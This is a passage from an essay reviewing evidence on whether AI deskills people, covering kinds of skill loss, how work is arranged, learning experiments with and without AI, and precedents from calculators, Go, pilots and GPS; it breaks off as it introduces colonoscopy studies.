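Choudhuri and colleagues add that it may be too soon to judge. When factories first got electricity, they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same machines in the same layout, and productivity barely rose for decades. The gains came after people rebuilt their work around the new technology. This analogy could be used to excuse almost any disappointing result, but it does suggest what to change. The junior lawyers used a tool designed to help them draft patents, and the result might have been different if they had been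 given a tool designed to teach them and time to learn from it.

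## The case that it depends on which skills are lost and how the work is arranged

A third group of writers accepts that people will lose some skills because of AI but thinks that counting those skills is a poor way to judge whether people will be worse off. People have given up plenty of skills without being worse off, so it matters which ones they lose. It also matters how employers and designers arrange the work, because the same AI could leave someone with nothing to do but click "accept", or with only the hardest part of the job.

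The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah made this case in *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay in The Atlantic in October 2025. "Every advance has cost something," he writes, in a passage that The Week's *‘Deskilling’* quotes. Literacy, for example, weakened people's memories but gave them new powers of analysis. Appiah considers only some losses benign, and distinguishes these from erosive losses, the loss of reserve skills, and what he calls "constitutive" loss.

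### Four kinds of loss

Losing a skill is harmless if nobody needs it any more. The blogger carlolc's *No, AI won't deskill students* gives the example of long division, which few adults could now do confidently on paper because they no longer need to.

People have long argued about which losses of skill are harmless. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god who offers the invention of writing to King Thamus. Thamus objects that it will "create forgetfulness in the learners' souls" and give them "the show of wisdom without the reality," in the translation quoted by The Baffler. He was probably right about memory, but few people today mind that they can't recite a long poem. His worry about false wisdom remains more relevant, because someone who owns many books can still mistake having them for knowing what is in them. A chatbot makes that mistake easier because it supplies an answer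 in the user's own words.

A loss is erosive if people still need the skill in their ordinary work. The endoscopists who found fewer precancerous growths without AI may be an example, although *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 of them and that their patients differed before and after AI was introduced. Appiah thinks even this loss could be worth accepting. Another study found that AI raised cancer detection by about 20%, and he calls using it "plainly beneficial, regardless of whether individual clinicians became fractionally less sharp". That is a fair argument where the AI is always available, but a doctor may later move to a hospital that doesn't have it. The endoscopists' detection rate also fell by about a fifth, which is more than "fractionally" if the AI caused it.

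Reserve skills are different because people seldom use them. Appiah compares people who supervise AI to a lifeguard who spends most days watching good swimmers in calm water but must act fast when somebody gets into trouble. Another example is celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position from the stars with a sextant, the time and a set of tables. The US Naval Academy dropped the subject as satellite positioning took over, then restored it in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. Most officers will never need it. Whether it is worth their time depends on how likely satellite positioning is to fail and how bad that would be.

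Constitutive loss is the loss of abilities such as judgement and imagination, which people value as part of who they are as well as for what they produce. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) gives the example of someone who relies on a language model to choose whom to date. The model might pick a good match, but the person would get no practice working out what they want. Ess, an ethicist, similarly worries about losing *phronesis*, the ancient Greek term for practical judgement that corrects itself as circumstances change.

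Better technology cannot make up for this kind of loss. If satellites never failed, nobody would need a sextant, but a perfect dating adviser would leave people with even less to decide. SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) describes a related argument from a November 2026 paper by the philosopher Sasha Mudd. Mudd argues that once people judge thinking only by its output, learning and writing look dispensable as soon as a machine can produce the same thing.

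Constitutive loss is also the hardest kind to demonstrate. People have always asked friends, parents and priests what to do with their lives, and deciding whose advice to take is itself a use of judgement. There is no agreed measure of how well someone runs their own life, so it is hard to show whether AI has made anyone worse at it.

### Skills that belong to people and tools together

Most people can lose a skill without society losing it, because much of what people can do depends on other people and on tools. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes how an airliner's pilots and instruments together keep track of its landing speeds. Before landing, the pilots look up the right speeds for the plane's weight on a card and set small markers at those speeds around the airspeed dial. Neither pilot then has to remember the numbers, because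 both can see where the needle is relative to the markers. One reader of carlolc's essay applies this idea to AI.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998 and argued that the mind extends into objects such as shopping lists and photo albums. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues similarly that external aids have always been part of human intelligence. According to the paper, the danger is delegation without structure, in which AI takes over evaluating and deciding while people gain no new role.

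This idea makes many individual losses look less serious. carlolc points out that we already pay to train a few surgeons and pilots to manage when their equipment fails, so that everyone else can stop worrying about it. Celestial navigation survived in much the same way, because merchant ship officers still had to learn it for their licences while the Naval Academy wasn't teaching it.

But what people and tools can do together is a measure of assisted performance. A cockpit crew that tracks its speeds perfectly with instruments may still be in trouble if the airspeed dial breaks, depending on what the pilots know without it. So even if skill is distributed across people and tools, some people still need to be tested unaided, though fewer of them have to pass.

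### Where a worker still uses skill

This view also holds that a skill worth keeping can survive the arrival of AI if the work still requires it. Crowston and Bolici offer a model for predicting when that will happen. In their model, a worker assesses the task, gives the AI an input, judges the result, then accepts it, edits it or tries again, and uses it to complete the task. The prediction depends on whether an expert would do each step better than a novice.

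If expertise hardly matters at any step, a novice with AI will perform about as well as an expert, which Crowston and Bolici call a levelling effect. If expertise matters a great deal, AI will widen the gap between novices and experts, a multiplier effect. AI may also speed up the work without changing the skills involved.

Noy and Zhang's writing experiment fits the description of levelling. They gave a task to 453 professionals, and those with ChatGPT mostly pasted in the instructions and submitted the answer with little or no editing. People who had done worse on an earlier task improved more. Crowston and Bolici assume that everyone could tell whether the answer was good enough, so better writers had no chance to use their extra ability.

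In a study by Wang and colleagues, an AI proposed billing codes for patients' records, and medical coders had to reject the wrong ones. Experienced coders could do this faster, so they gained more from the AI than beginners did. Choudhury and colleagues found that expertise also mattered in patent searches. They asked 221 business students to use an AI that suggested search terms to look for an earlier patent that would invalidate a new claim. The earlier patent used different language, so the students were unlikely to find it without expert advice about which terms to add.

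Jia and colleagues studied credit-card sales in which an AI took over all the first calls to find out who was interested, and human agents then tried to sell to those people. The best agents were 2.8 times more likely to make a sale than the worst. The researchers attributed this to better sales scripts and an ability to answer questions that the agents' training hadn't covered. Crowston and Bolici count this as upskilling, because the agents no longer made the routine calls and their remaining work demanded more skill.

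It is the only case of upskilling among the eleven entries in their summary. They classify six as deskilling and four as maintaining skill. They had expected experts to benefit from writing better prompts, but found no study in which this happened. Where experts had an advantage, it came from judging and using the AI's output.

Crowston and Bolici infer these labels mostly from who performed better with the AI, and they call it an open question whether novices who use such a system learn to do the task independently. The sample is also small, and the AI systems in it are old. Their age matters because the model implies that the same job can change category as the AI improves. The medical coders' experience was valuable because they could catch the AI's mistakes, and a more accurate AI would make fewer of them.

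A more accurate AI can also make people less careful. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters assessed job applications with AI systems of differing quality. Expert recruiters with a less accurate system were more likely to read the applications carefully themselves, and they judged them more accurately than recruiters who trusted the better system.

Designers can respond by building in a step that needs thought. Crowston and Bolici cite a system that gives advice but requires the user to make the final decision, and another whose explanations improved novices' skills. Employers can also enlarge the job. In a paper mill that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, automation let production workers control more of the process, and they took over some of the managers' functions. These examples show that some workplaces can avoid deskilling, but they don't show that most employers will choose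 to.

### Who decides that a skill may go

In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) observes that people praise "unlearning" and deplore "deskilling", although both words can describe the same event, such as giving up long division. He proposes defining unlearning as "deskilling you choose", where the skill no longer has value to you. He reads Braverman as objecting mainly to managers making that choice for workers.

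Letting employers decide alone carries practical risks. Managers tend to underestimate how much expertise their staff's work takes, according to Crowston and Bolici, so they may treat too much of it as replaceable. If results with the AI stay satisfactory, they may also be tempted to hire less skilled people and train them less, especially in jobs with high turnover such as customer support. Crowston and Bolici therefore want the people who do the work to help design the system. Workers aren't perfect judges either. A doctor might happily give up a skill that a patient, who had no say in the decision, will need during a power cut.

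People often come to rely on AI without anyone deciding that they should. *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) uses the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt", which means relying on something that works without understanding why. Aspirin, for example, was sold for most of a century before anyone could explain its effects. Institutions used to take on such debt deliberately, because somebody had to acquire a system, fit it into the work and decide what to ask it. Now anyone who has to write something can take it on in a few seconds by using generative AI.

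*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how people could unintentionally lose a skill through a series of sensible choices. A busy person hands over to AI whichever task frees the most attention for difficult decisions. If that is the same task every time, the person never practises it. The paper finds no sure remedy, because handing that task over first is often the right choice. It suggests that people reflect on how their abilities may be declining, but the experiments on learning painters' styles give some reason to doubt that people would notice.

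### Whether anyone can tell in advance which skills matter

Appiah's categories are easiest to apply in hindsight. carlolc argues that we mostly don't need to apply them in advance, because people will keep the skills they still need. Students who rely on AI for a task it does badly will get bad marks, so they will have a reason to learn the skill. If AI does the task reliably well, they no longer need the skill. On this view, anyone who wants to keep a skill alive should have to show why.

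The argument works only if people discover that they need a skill while they still have time to learn it. carlolc accepts that some won't, and blames universities that let students pass with fluent but empty work. carlolc also makes exceptions for emergencies and for habits that form best early in life. These exceptions are sensible, but a school or hospital can't apply them without first working out which skills they cover, so it still faces the original question.

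People also disagree about whether someone can judge work they couldn't produce. carlolc thinks they can, since a good editor may be unable to write a novel and many football coaches were mediocre players. On this view, producing work is only one way to learn to judge it, and students could instead learn by judging the AI's work and having a teacher correct their judgments. One group of programmers found more errors in code they had written than in code they had made with AI, which suggests that producing something helps people judge it. But nobody had trained those programmers to judge code in the way carlolc proposes.

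One of carlolc's readers replies that a machine that lifts heavy weights doesn't remove the benefit of lifting them yourself. On this view, writing essays builds abilities useful for much else. If so, a skill can look obsolete because nobody needs its product, even though people still need what they gained from practising it. This makes it harder to predict which losses will matter, because you would have to know everything people learned from the practice.

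*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* proposes protecting the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy, a test people could apply beforehand. Its examples include making informed decisions over a lifetime, taking part in democracy, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral thinking. The test plausibly separates choosing a partner from vacuuming a floor. It is less helpful with cases in between, since reading a contract or checking a statistic could also count as part of making informed decisions. The list of things AI cannot simulate may also need frequent revision.

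Some skills will be easier to recover than others if dropping them turns out to be a mistake. The Naval Academy could resume teaching celestial navigation because the tables, the instruments and people who knew how to use them still existed. If a skill depends mainly on practitioners' experience and all of them have retired, a school that wants to teach it again will have nobody to hire.

### When everyone relies on the same tool

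The idea that skill survives in a network depends on one part being able to take over when another fails. This is less likely if all the parts rely on the same AI. According to New Scientist, Clark himself worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack cuts off those services. A hospital can usually borrow a specialist from another hospital, but not if both have relied on the same company's model and it stops working for everyone.

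Shared errors may be a bigger problem than outages, because people may not notice them. Suppose two reviewers each miss one mistake in ten. If their lapses are unrelated, they will both miss only about one mistake in a hundred. If both rely entirely on the same AI, and it also misses one in ten, then one in ten will get through. People can also fail to notice when someone tampers with a tool they trust. In a 2019 University of Waterloo experiment described by New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words to help themselves remember it. When a word was later added to the list, they felt highly confident that it had been there originally.

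A good backup fails for different reasons than the main tool does. Clouds can make a sextant unusable and jamming can disable a satellite receiver, but a single cause seldom disables both. A second AI model may be a weaker backup if its makers trained it on much the same text. People who can do the work unaided are a better backup, provided they practise without the tool.

Those people can also find answers to problems that nobody in the network has met before, which a backup tool may not be able to do. The customer-support assistant worked by spreading the best agents' methods to everyone else. If customers start asking about something new, some agent has to work out the answer before the AI can pass it on. Crowston and Bolici ask who will do that "if there are no longer any experts doing the tasks". AI might eventually find such answers itself. Until it can do so reliably, a network in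 which everyone uses the same assistant could perform very well on familiar problems while losing its ability to solve new ones.

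## What people who learn with AI can do without it

Whether a society keeps enough people who can work unaided depends partly on what people learn while using AI. Researchers can test this by letting people learn or practise with AI, then measuring how well they do without it. Some of these experiments have found losses and others gains. Most involve people learning something new, so they are better evidence about never-skilling than about atrophy, which is the worry with experienced workers such as endoscopists.

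### Learners who did worse without AI

The best-known evidence of a loss comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised by Fan, with about a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot that would solve problems if asked. They scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Other pupils used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher in practice than pupils without AI, and the two groups' exam scores did not differ detectably.

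The hints seem to have prevented most or all of the harm, but they didn't produce a gain close to the one during practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were getting far ahead, when one was falling behind and the other was roughly level.

Losses can also last. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

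Experienced adults can miss out on learning too. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind it.

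The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap may be slightly smaller, since the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could easily explain that difference. The groups differed most at finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

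This was a small experiment, and the quiz came only minutes after the tasks. But the assistant was a chatbot that people had to ask for help, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss from newer tools that write code with less prompting. Their early trials also showed that it has become hard to find people who will work without AI. In two of them, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, so the researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

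Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only ten to fifteen minutes of working with AI. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the others solved 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the others.

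This first experiment had a flaw in how it excluded people who couldn't do fractions. Anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems was dropped, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by asking it for answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. Many of the weakest people therefore stayed in the AI group while similar people were dropped from the other group, which would have produced a gap even if AI had no effect.

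Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy problems before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to six points, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The difference in skipping was now small enough to be due to chance. In a third experiment, which used reading comprehension instead of fractions, the AI group solved 76% and the others 89%.

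The people without AI had just had more practice. The AI users' skills had not atrophied, since nobody forgets how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The AI users may also have lost patience, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because working something out feels slow after a run of instant answers. They had little reason to persist, since they got the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it. A student in an exam would probably try harder. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last even an hour.

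### Learners who did better without AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write a short essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT. All of the students then took a test without AI, notes or internet.

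Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. They were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead on a surprise test a week later. They also wrote better essays without AI.

These results are less certain than they sound. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but the gains on that test were not quite statistically significant.

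Different incentives may explain why these students gained when the programmers learning Trio lost. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers. Students in both groups spent about 33 minutes on the work, but those with AI spent slightly less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to finish as fast as they could. Rewarding correct answers may encourage people to use a chatbot to learn, while asking for speed may encourage them to use it just to finish the task. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also differed in subject and participants.

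A much larger trial found gains on university exams. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design AI tools for their own classes. The trial covered 55 classes and 7,200 students, with classes randomly assigned to get their tools immediately or wait at least a term. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions, and others had the AI play a character, such as a client for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

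In supervised exams without AI, scores in classes with these tools rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations relative to classes still waiting for them. The researchers left out classes whose exams allowed AI or couldn't prevent its use. They hadn't planned this exclusion in advance, but it was sensible because otherwise they would have measured assisted performance.

The students in the waiting classes could still use ChatGPT, and many had probably used it for homework. The trial therefore suggests that AI designed by a teacher is better than whatever students do when left to themselves. It doesn't show that students now learn more than they would have if AI did not exist, which is the comparison needed to measure net skill change.

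Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with good human teaching. Students in a Harvard physics course learned more than twice as much from a lesson with the tutor as from a class in which they solved problems together, and in less time. Classes of this kind usually teach more than lectures do. But the researchers had written the tutor's solutions and told it to reveal them one step at a time, so the result is little evidence of how much a student would learn alone with an ordinary chatbot.

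AI can also help people practise skills that have little to do with schoolwork. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 Americans to comfort someone by text message. A chatbot played the person in trouble, who might have lost a job or a relative. Participants wrote every reply themselves, and some received feedback from an AI coach between conversations.

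People who used the coach improved more than people who got no feedback. They improved by 0.59 standard deviations at encouraging the other person to say more, and by nearly half a standard deviation each at acknowledging feelings and showing they had understood. About 22% of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of people who got no feedback and 9% of people who watched two training videos totaling 90 seconds.

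An AI scored these conversations, but people who compared pairs of them also tended to find the higher-scoring ones more empathic. The improvement appeared in conversations with a chatbot during a single session, so we don't know whether the participants would be any better at comforting a real friend a month later.

Some workers have kept part of what they gained from using AI on the job, even when it was unavailable. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant sometimes had outages. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that during these outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned better answers by repeatedly seeing the AI's suggestions. However, handling a chat faster doesn't necessarily mean handling it well.

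Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training used AI to do data science. The consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had the tool, and the researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations. This is evidence against the idea that learning with AI usually does harm. But the average includes tutors that researchers designed to teach, while most students use chatbots that will do the work if asked. Small trials like these also can't show how skills are changing across a whole society.

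### Who does the thinking

The best explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves instead of leaving it to the AI. The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot could skip the reasoning that the exam later required. The people learning to comfort others had to come up with their own words before the AI commented on them.

This difference also appears among people using the same tool. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the programmers who had AI into six patterns of use.

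| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
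| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of programmers who had no AI. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors learned least and took longest. The two highest scorers let the AI write their code, much like the people who handed over everything, but then asked it questions until they understood. Two people are too few to prove anything, but their scores suggest that people can learn by thinking a problem through after the AI answers as well as before.

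Contractor and Reyes found something similar when they read their students' conversations with ChatGPT. About 61% of the students who used it did so mainly to get help with their own work, for example by asking it to explain a concept. Another 9%, or roughly half a dozen students, had it do the work for them. This small group's essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. When they wrote unaided a week later, they had no advantage left, while the students who had asked for help with their own work were still ahead.

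In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Contractor and Reyes also cite Strömberg and colleagues' study of Chinese secondary-school students, in which AI lowered exam scores mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. Exam scores were just as high for students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as their classmates.

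People chose how to use AI, so these findings don't prove that the way they used it caused the difference. A programmer who already half understands Trio can ask a good question about it, while one who is lost may see no option but to paste in the AI's code. Some people may have asked for answers because they were bored or tired, and would have done badly however they used AI.

In the fractions experiment, 37 people in the AI group said they hadn't used the chatbot. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the people who never had a chatbot. Both groups had practised unaided, so the gap probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use a chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but those were too few and too easy to reveal much about ability or motivation.

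Researchers can get better evidence by assigning how people use AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards doing more of the work themselves. In four of them, those learners later scored higher without AI. The hints in the Turkish trial, for instance, raised exam scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the plain chatbot. Requiring learners to take notes raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations, and giving them a structured sequence of prompts raised scores by 0.78.

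The other two experiments found no benefit. In one, students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them than from ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores didn't rise. They may have found another way to avoid thinking, or pasting questions may not have been what kept their scores down.

Even these experiments don't control how much people think, because, as Fan points out, researchers can assign someone a tool but can't make them use it thoughtfully. A student given hints can click through them without reading, and one given a complete solution can check it line by line.

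*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. Some could pay a small part of their winnings to have the AI reveal where one object went, and the researchers varied the price to influence their behaviour. When help was cheaper, people asked for it about twice as often. Their speed at placing objects correctly, measured before and after the AI was available, then improved less than that of people with no AI. But both differences were weak enough that chance could plausibly explain them.

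Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking AI for help improved more. After accounting for this, they found that the number of requests made no clear difference. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces thinking. But people chose how long to work alone, so this result has the same weakness as the others.

Making learners do more isn't always better. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Feedback that only prompted them to reflect led to revisions about 12% of the time, compared with about 27% for feedback that also gave direct advice. Beginners often didn't know how to respond to questions about their own thinking.

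This may also help explain why the patent lawyers' results depended on experience. The junior lawyers' average didn't change, but Yao notes that juniors who had used the assistant were more likely than other juniors to do either badly or well without it. Autor and colleagues infer that some juniors learned faster with AI while others relied on it instead of learning. If so, an average change of zero could hide both upskilling and never-skilling in the same group.

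### Learning over several years

Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few months. Records from online learning platforms cover much longer periods, but they usually don't show who used AI.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of data from ALEKS, a program that teaches mathematics, to compare two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but a problem that requires reading and adjusting a graph on the screen is harder to give to a chatbot. If students were using AI to avoid work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

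By the autumn of 2025, the relative fall in time spent on word problems was 27% among college students, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change among fifth graders, who are about ten years old and have less freedom to use AI. The time students took on word problems in supervised placement tests didn't fall, which suggests they hadn't simply become quicker at them.

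They also seem to have learned less. In the supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60% of word problems right, they would now get about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. AI would explain why the results moved in opposite directions, because students could use it only in the unsupervised tests. A change in the curriculum or in the kind of student taking the tests would normally move both results in the same direction.

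The estimate of lost learning is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The study-time data and the test results also come from different groups of students, so Rismanchian and colleagues can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly.

These results may be compatible with those from Middlebury. Contractor and Reyes gave all students the same amount of time, and those with AI learned more. They warn that students outside the laboratory may use AI to finish sooner. A student who learns a fifth more per hour but studies for a quarter less time learns less overall.

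Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. He looked for signs of AI use in how they practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections after a failure. Most users who showed stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release improved less in the site's ratings. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of around 300.

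Yao found no clear link between these signs and rating gains among users who had also reached the finals of elite contests that ban AI. Among university finalists who had taken up competitive programming since AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern did better in the finals. He suggests that people who let AI practise for them rarely get through the qualifying rounds, so most finalists who use AI are using it to practise more effectively.

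The evidence for this explanation is thin. The change in how people practised doesn't match the timing of ChatGPT's release. It was also largest on difficult problems, where AI helped least, which is odd if AI caused it. The positive result at the university finals rests on only 80 contest entries from these newer programmers. The ALEKS study is more convincing because what it found by comparing supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain without AI.

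### Calculators and chess computers

People who think these worries are overblown often point to the pocket calculator, which mostly didn't ruin children's arithmetic as many teachers had expected. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found no harm to pupils' skills even when tests didn't allow calculators. Pupils gained most when they used calculators in both lessons and tests.

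This is good evidence that a tool can take over part of a skill without preventing people from learning it. But a calculator takes over much less than a chatbot can. Suppose a question asks how long two trains travelling towards each other will take to meet. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out that the distance should be divided by the sum of the speeds, while a pupil with a chatbot can paste in the question. Rismanchian and colleagues use Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any checking. They distinguish it from offloading a single step, such as a multiplication.

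Teachers also had more control over calculators than they have over chatbots. In the studies that Hembree and Dessart combined, pupils used calculators as part of a course and kept learning arithmetic by hand. A teacher can do little about a chatbot on a student's phone at home. The calculator studies are therefore more like the trial at 19 universities, where instructors designed the tools and scores rose, than the unsupervised practice on ALEKS.

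The exception in fourth grade may matter more now. Liu and colleagues point out that children need fractions to learn algebra, even if a machine can do the fractions for them. A child who hands each new topic over to a machine may reach algebra without the skills it requires. Calculators posed this risk only in arithmetic, but chatbots could pose it in almost any subject.

The comparison also understates what AI could do for learners. AI could explain why an answer is wrong or notice that a pupil keeps making the same mistake, which a calculator can't do. Chess computers may be a better precedent in this respect. In a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Yao cites, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gain going to weaker players. The computer took the place of a human opponent, so the player still had to choose every move. Tournaments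 also banned computers, so players who wanted to win had to learn to play without one. Students whose exams ban AI have a similar reason to do their own thinking when they practise, but those graded only on work done at home do not.

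## Whether practised people lose the skills they hand to machines

An experienced worker has more skill to lose than a student, but also more to fall back on. Researchers know less about skill atrophy than about learning, because atrophy may take years to appear and experienced professionals rarely have time for experiments. The best evidence on older machines comes from pilots, accountants and drivers. The best evidence on AI comes almost entirely from one medical procedure, colonoscopy, and the results conflict.

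### Pilots, accountants and drivers

Autopilots have done most of the flying on airliners for decades, so if people lose the skills they hand to machines, pilots should show it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the controls well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display, working out the next step of a route and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who followed the flight closely while the automation was on had kept more of these skills.

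*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this pattern, in which manual skills last better than cognitive ones, as the best available guide to what AI might do in other professions. But manual skills fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did, as Bainbridge would have expected. Casner's 16 pilots may have been too few to reveal a modest loss of this kind, and neither team tested the same pilots before and after they came to rely on automation.

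Rinta-Kahila's accountants seem to have lost more. According to Lenharo, they had relied on the same software, which was not AI, for more than a decade, and the loss extended to several routine tasks. This was a case study of one company, so it shows that such a loss can happen but not how often it does or how large it usually is. Some of the loss may also have been never-skilling, since the company is likely to have hired people during that decade who had never done the work by hand. Pilots have to fly in simulators periodically to keep their licences, but nobody seems to have asked the accountants to do anything similar.

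In *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives, then had them find their way around virtual environments without it. Those who had used GPS more did worse. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most in the meantime.

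People with a poor sense of direction might use satellite navigation more, which would produce the first result without any loss of skill. Dahmani and Bohbot found no sign that heavier users had thought themselves worse at navigating. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because people can misjudge their own sense of direction and 13 drivers is a tiny sample.

Losing one skill also doesn't mean that a person's thinking is getting worse in general. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Benge and Scullin's meta-analysis of 57 studies, which found that among more than 400,000 older adults, those who used more digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Healthier people may find technology easier to use, so the finding doesn't prove that technology protects anyone, but it weakens the case that relying on devices damages thinking in general.

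### Why Go players improved

Professional players of the board game Go got better after machines overtook them. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. The quality of moves rose significantly after such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves were increasingly good.

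Some of this improvement may be imitation. If players memorise the openings a program plays most often, another program will rate those openings highly. Still, the players had to choose their own moves during a game. Like the chess players who trained against computers, they used the machine only to study, whereas the accountants' software did the work for them. So even a very capable machine need not cause people's skills to atrophy, provided that they keep doing the task themselves.

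Colonoscopy falls somewhere in between. The doctor still does the whole examination, but the AI takes over part of the looking.

### Measuring how well a doctor looks

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while looking for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The AI tools in the studies below analyse the video in real time and mark anything that looks like a growth.

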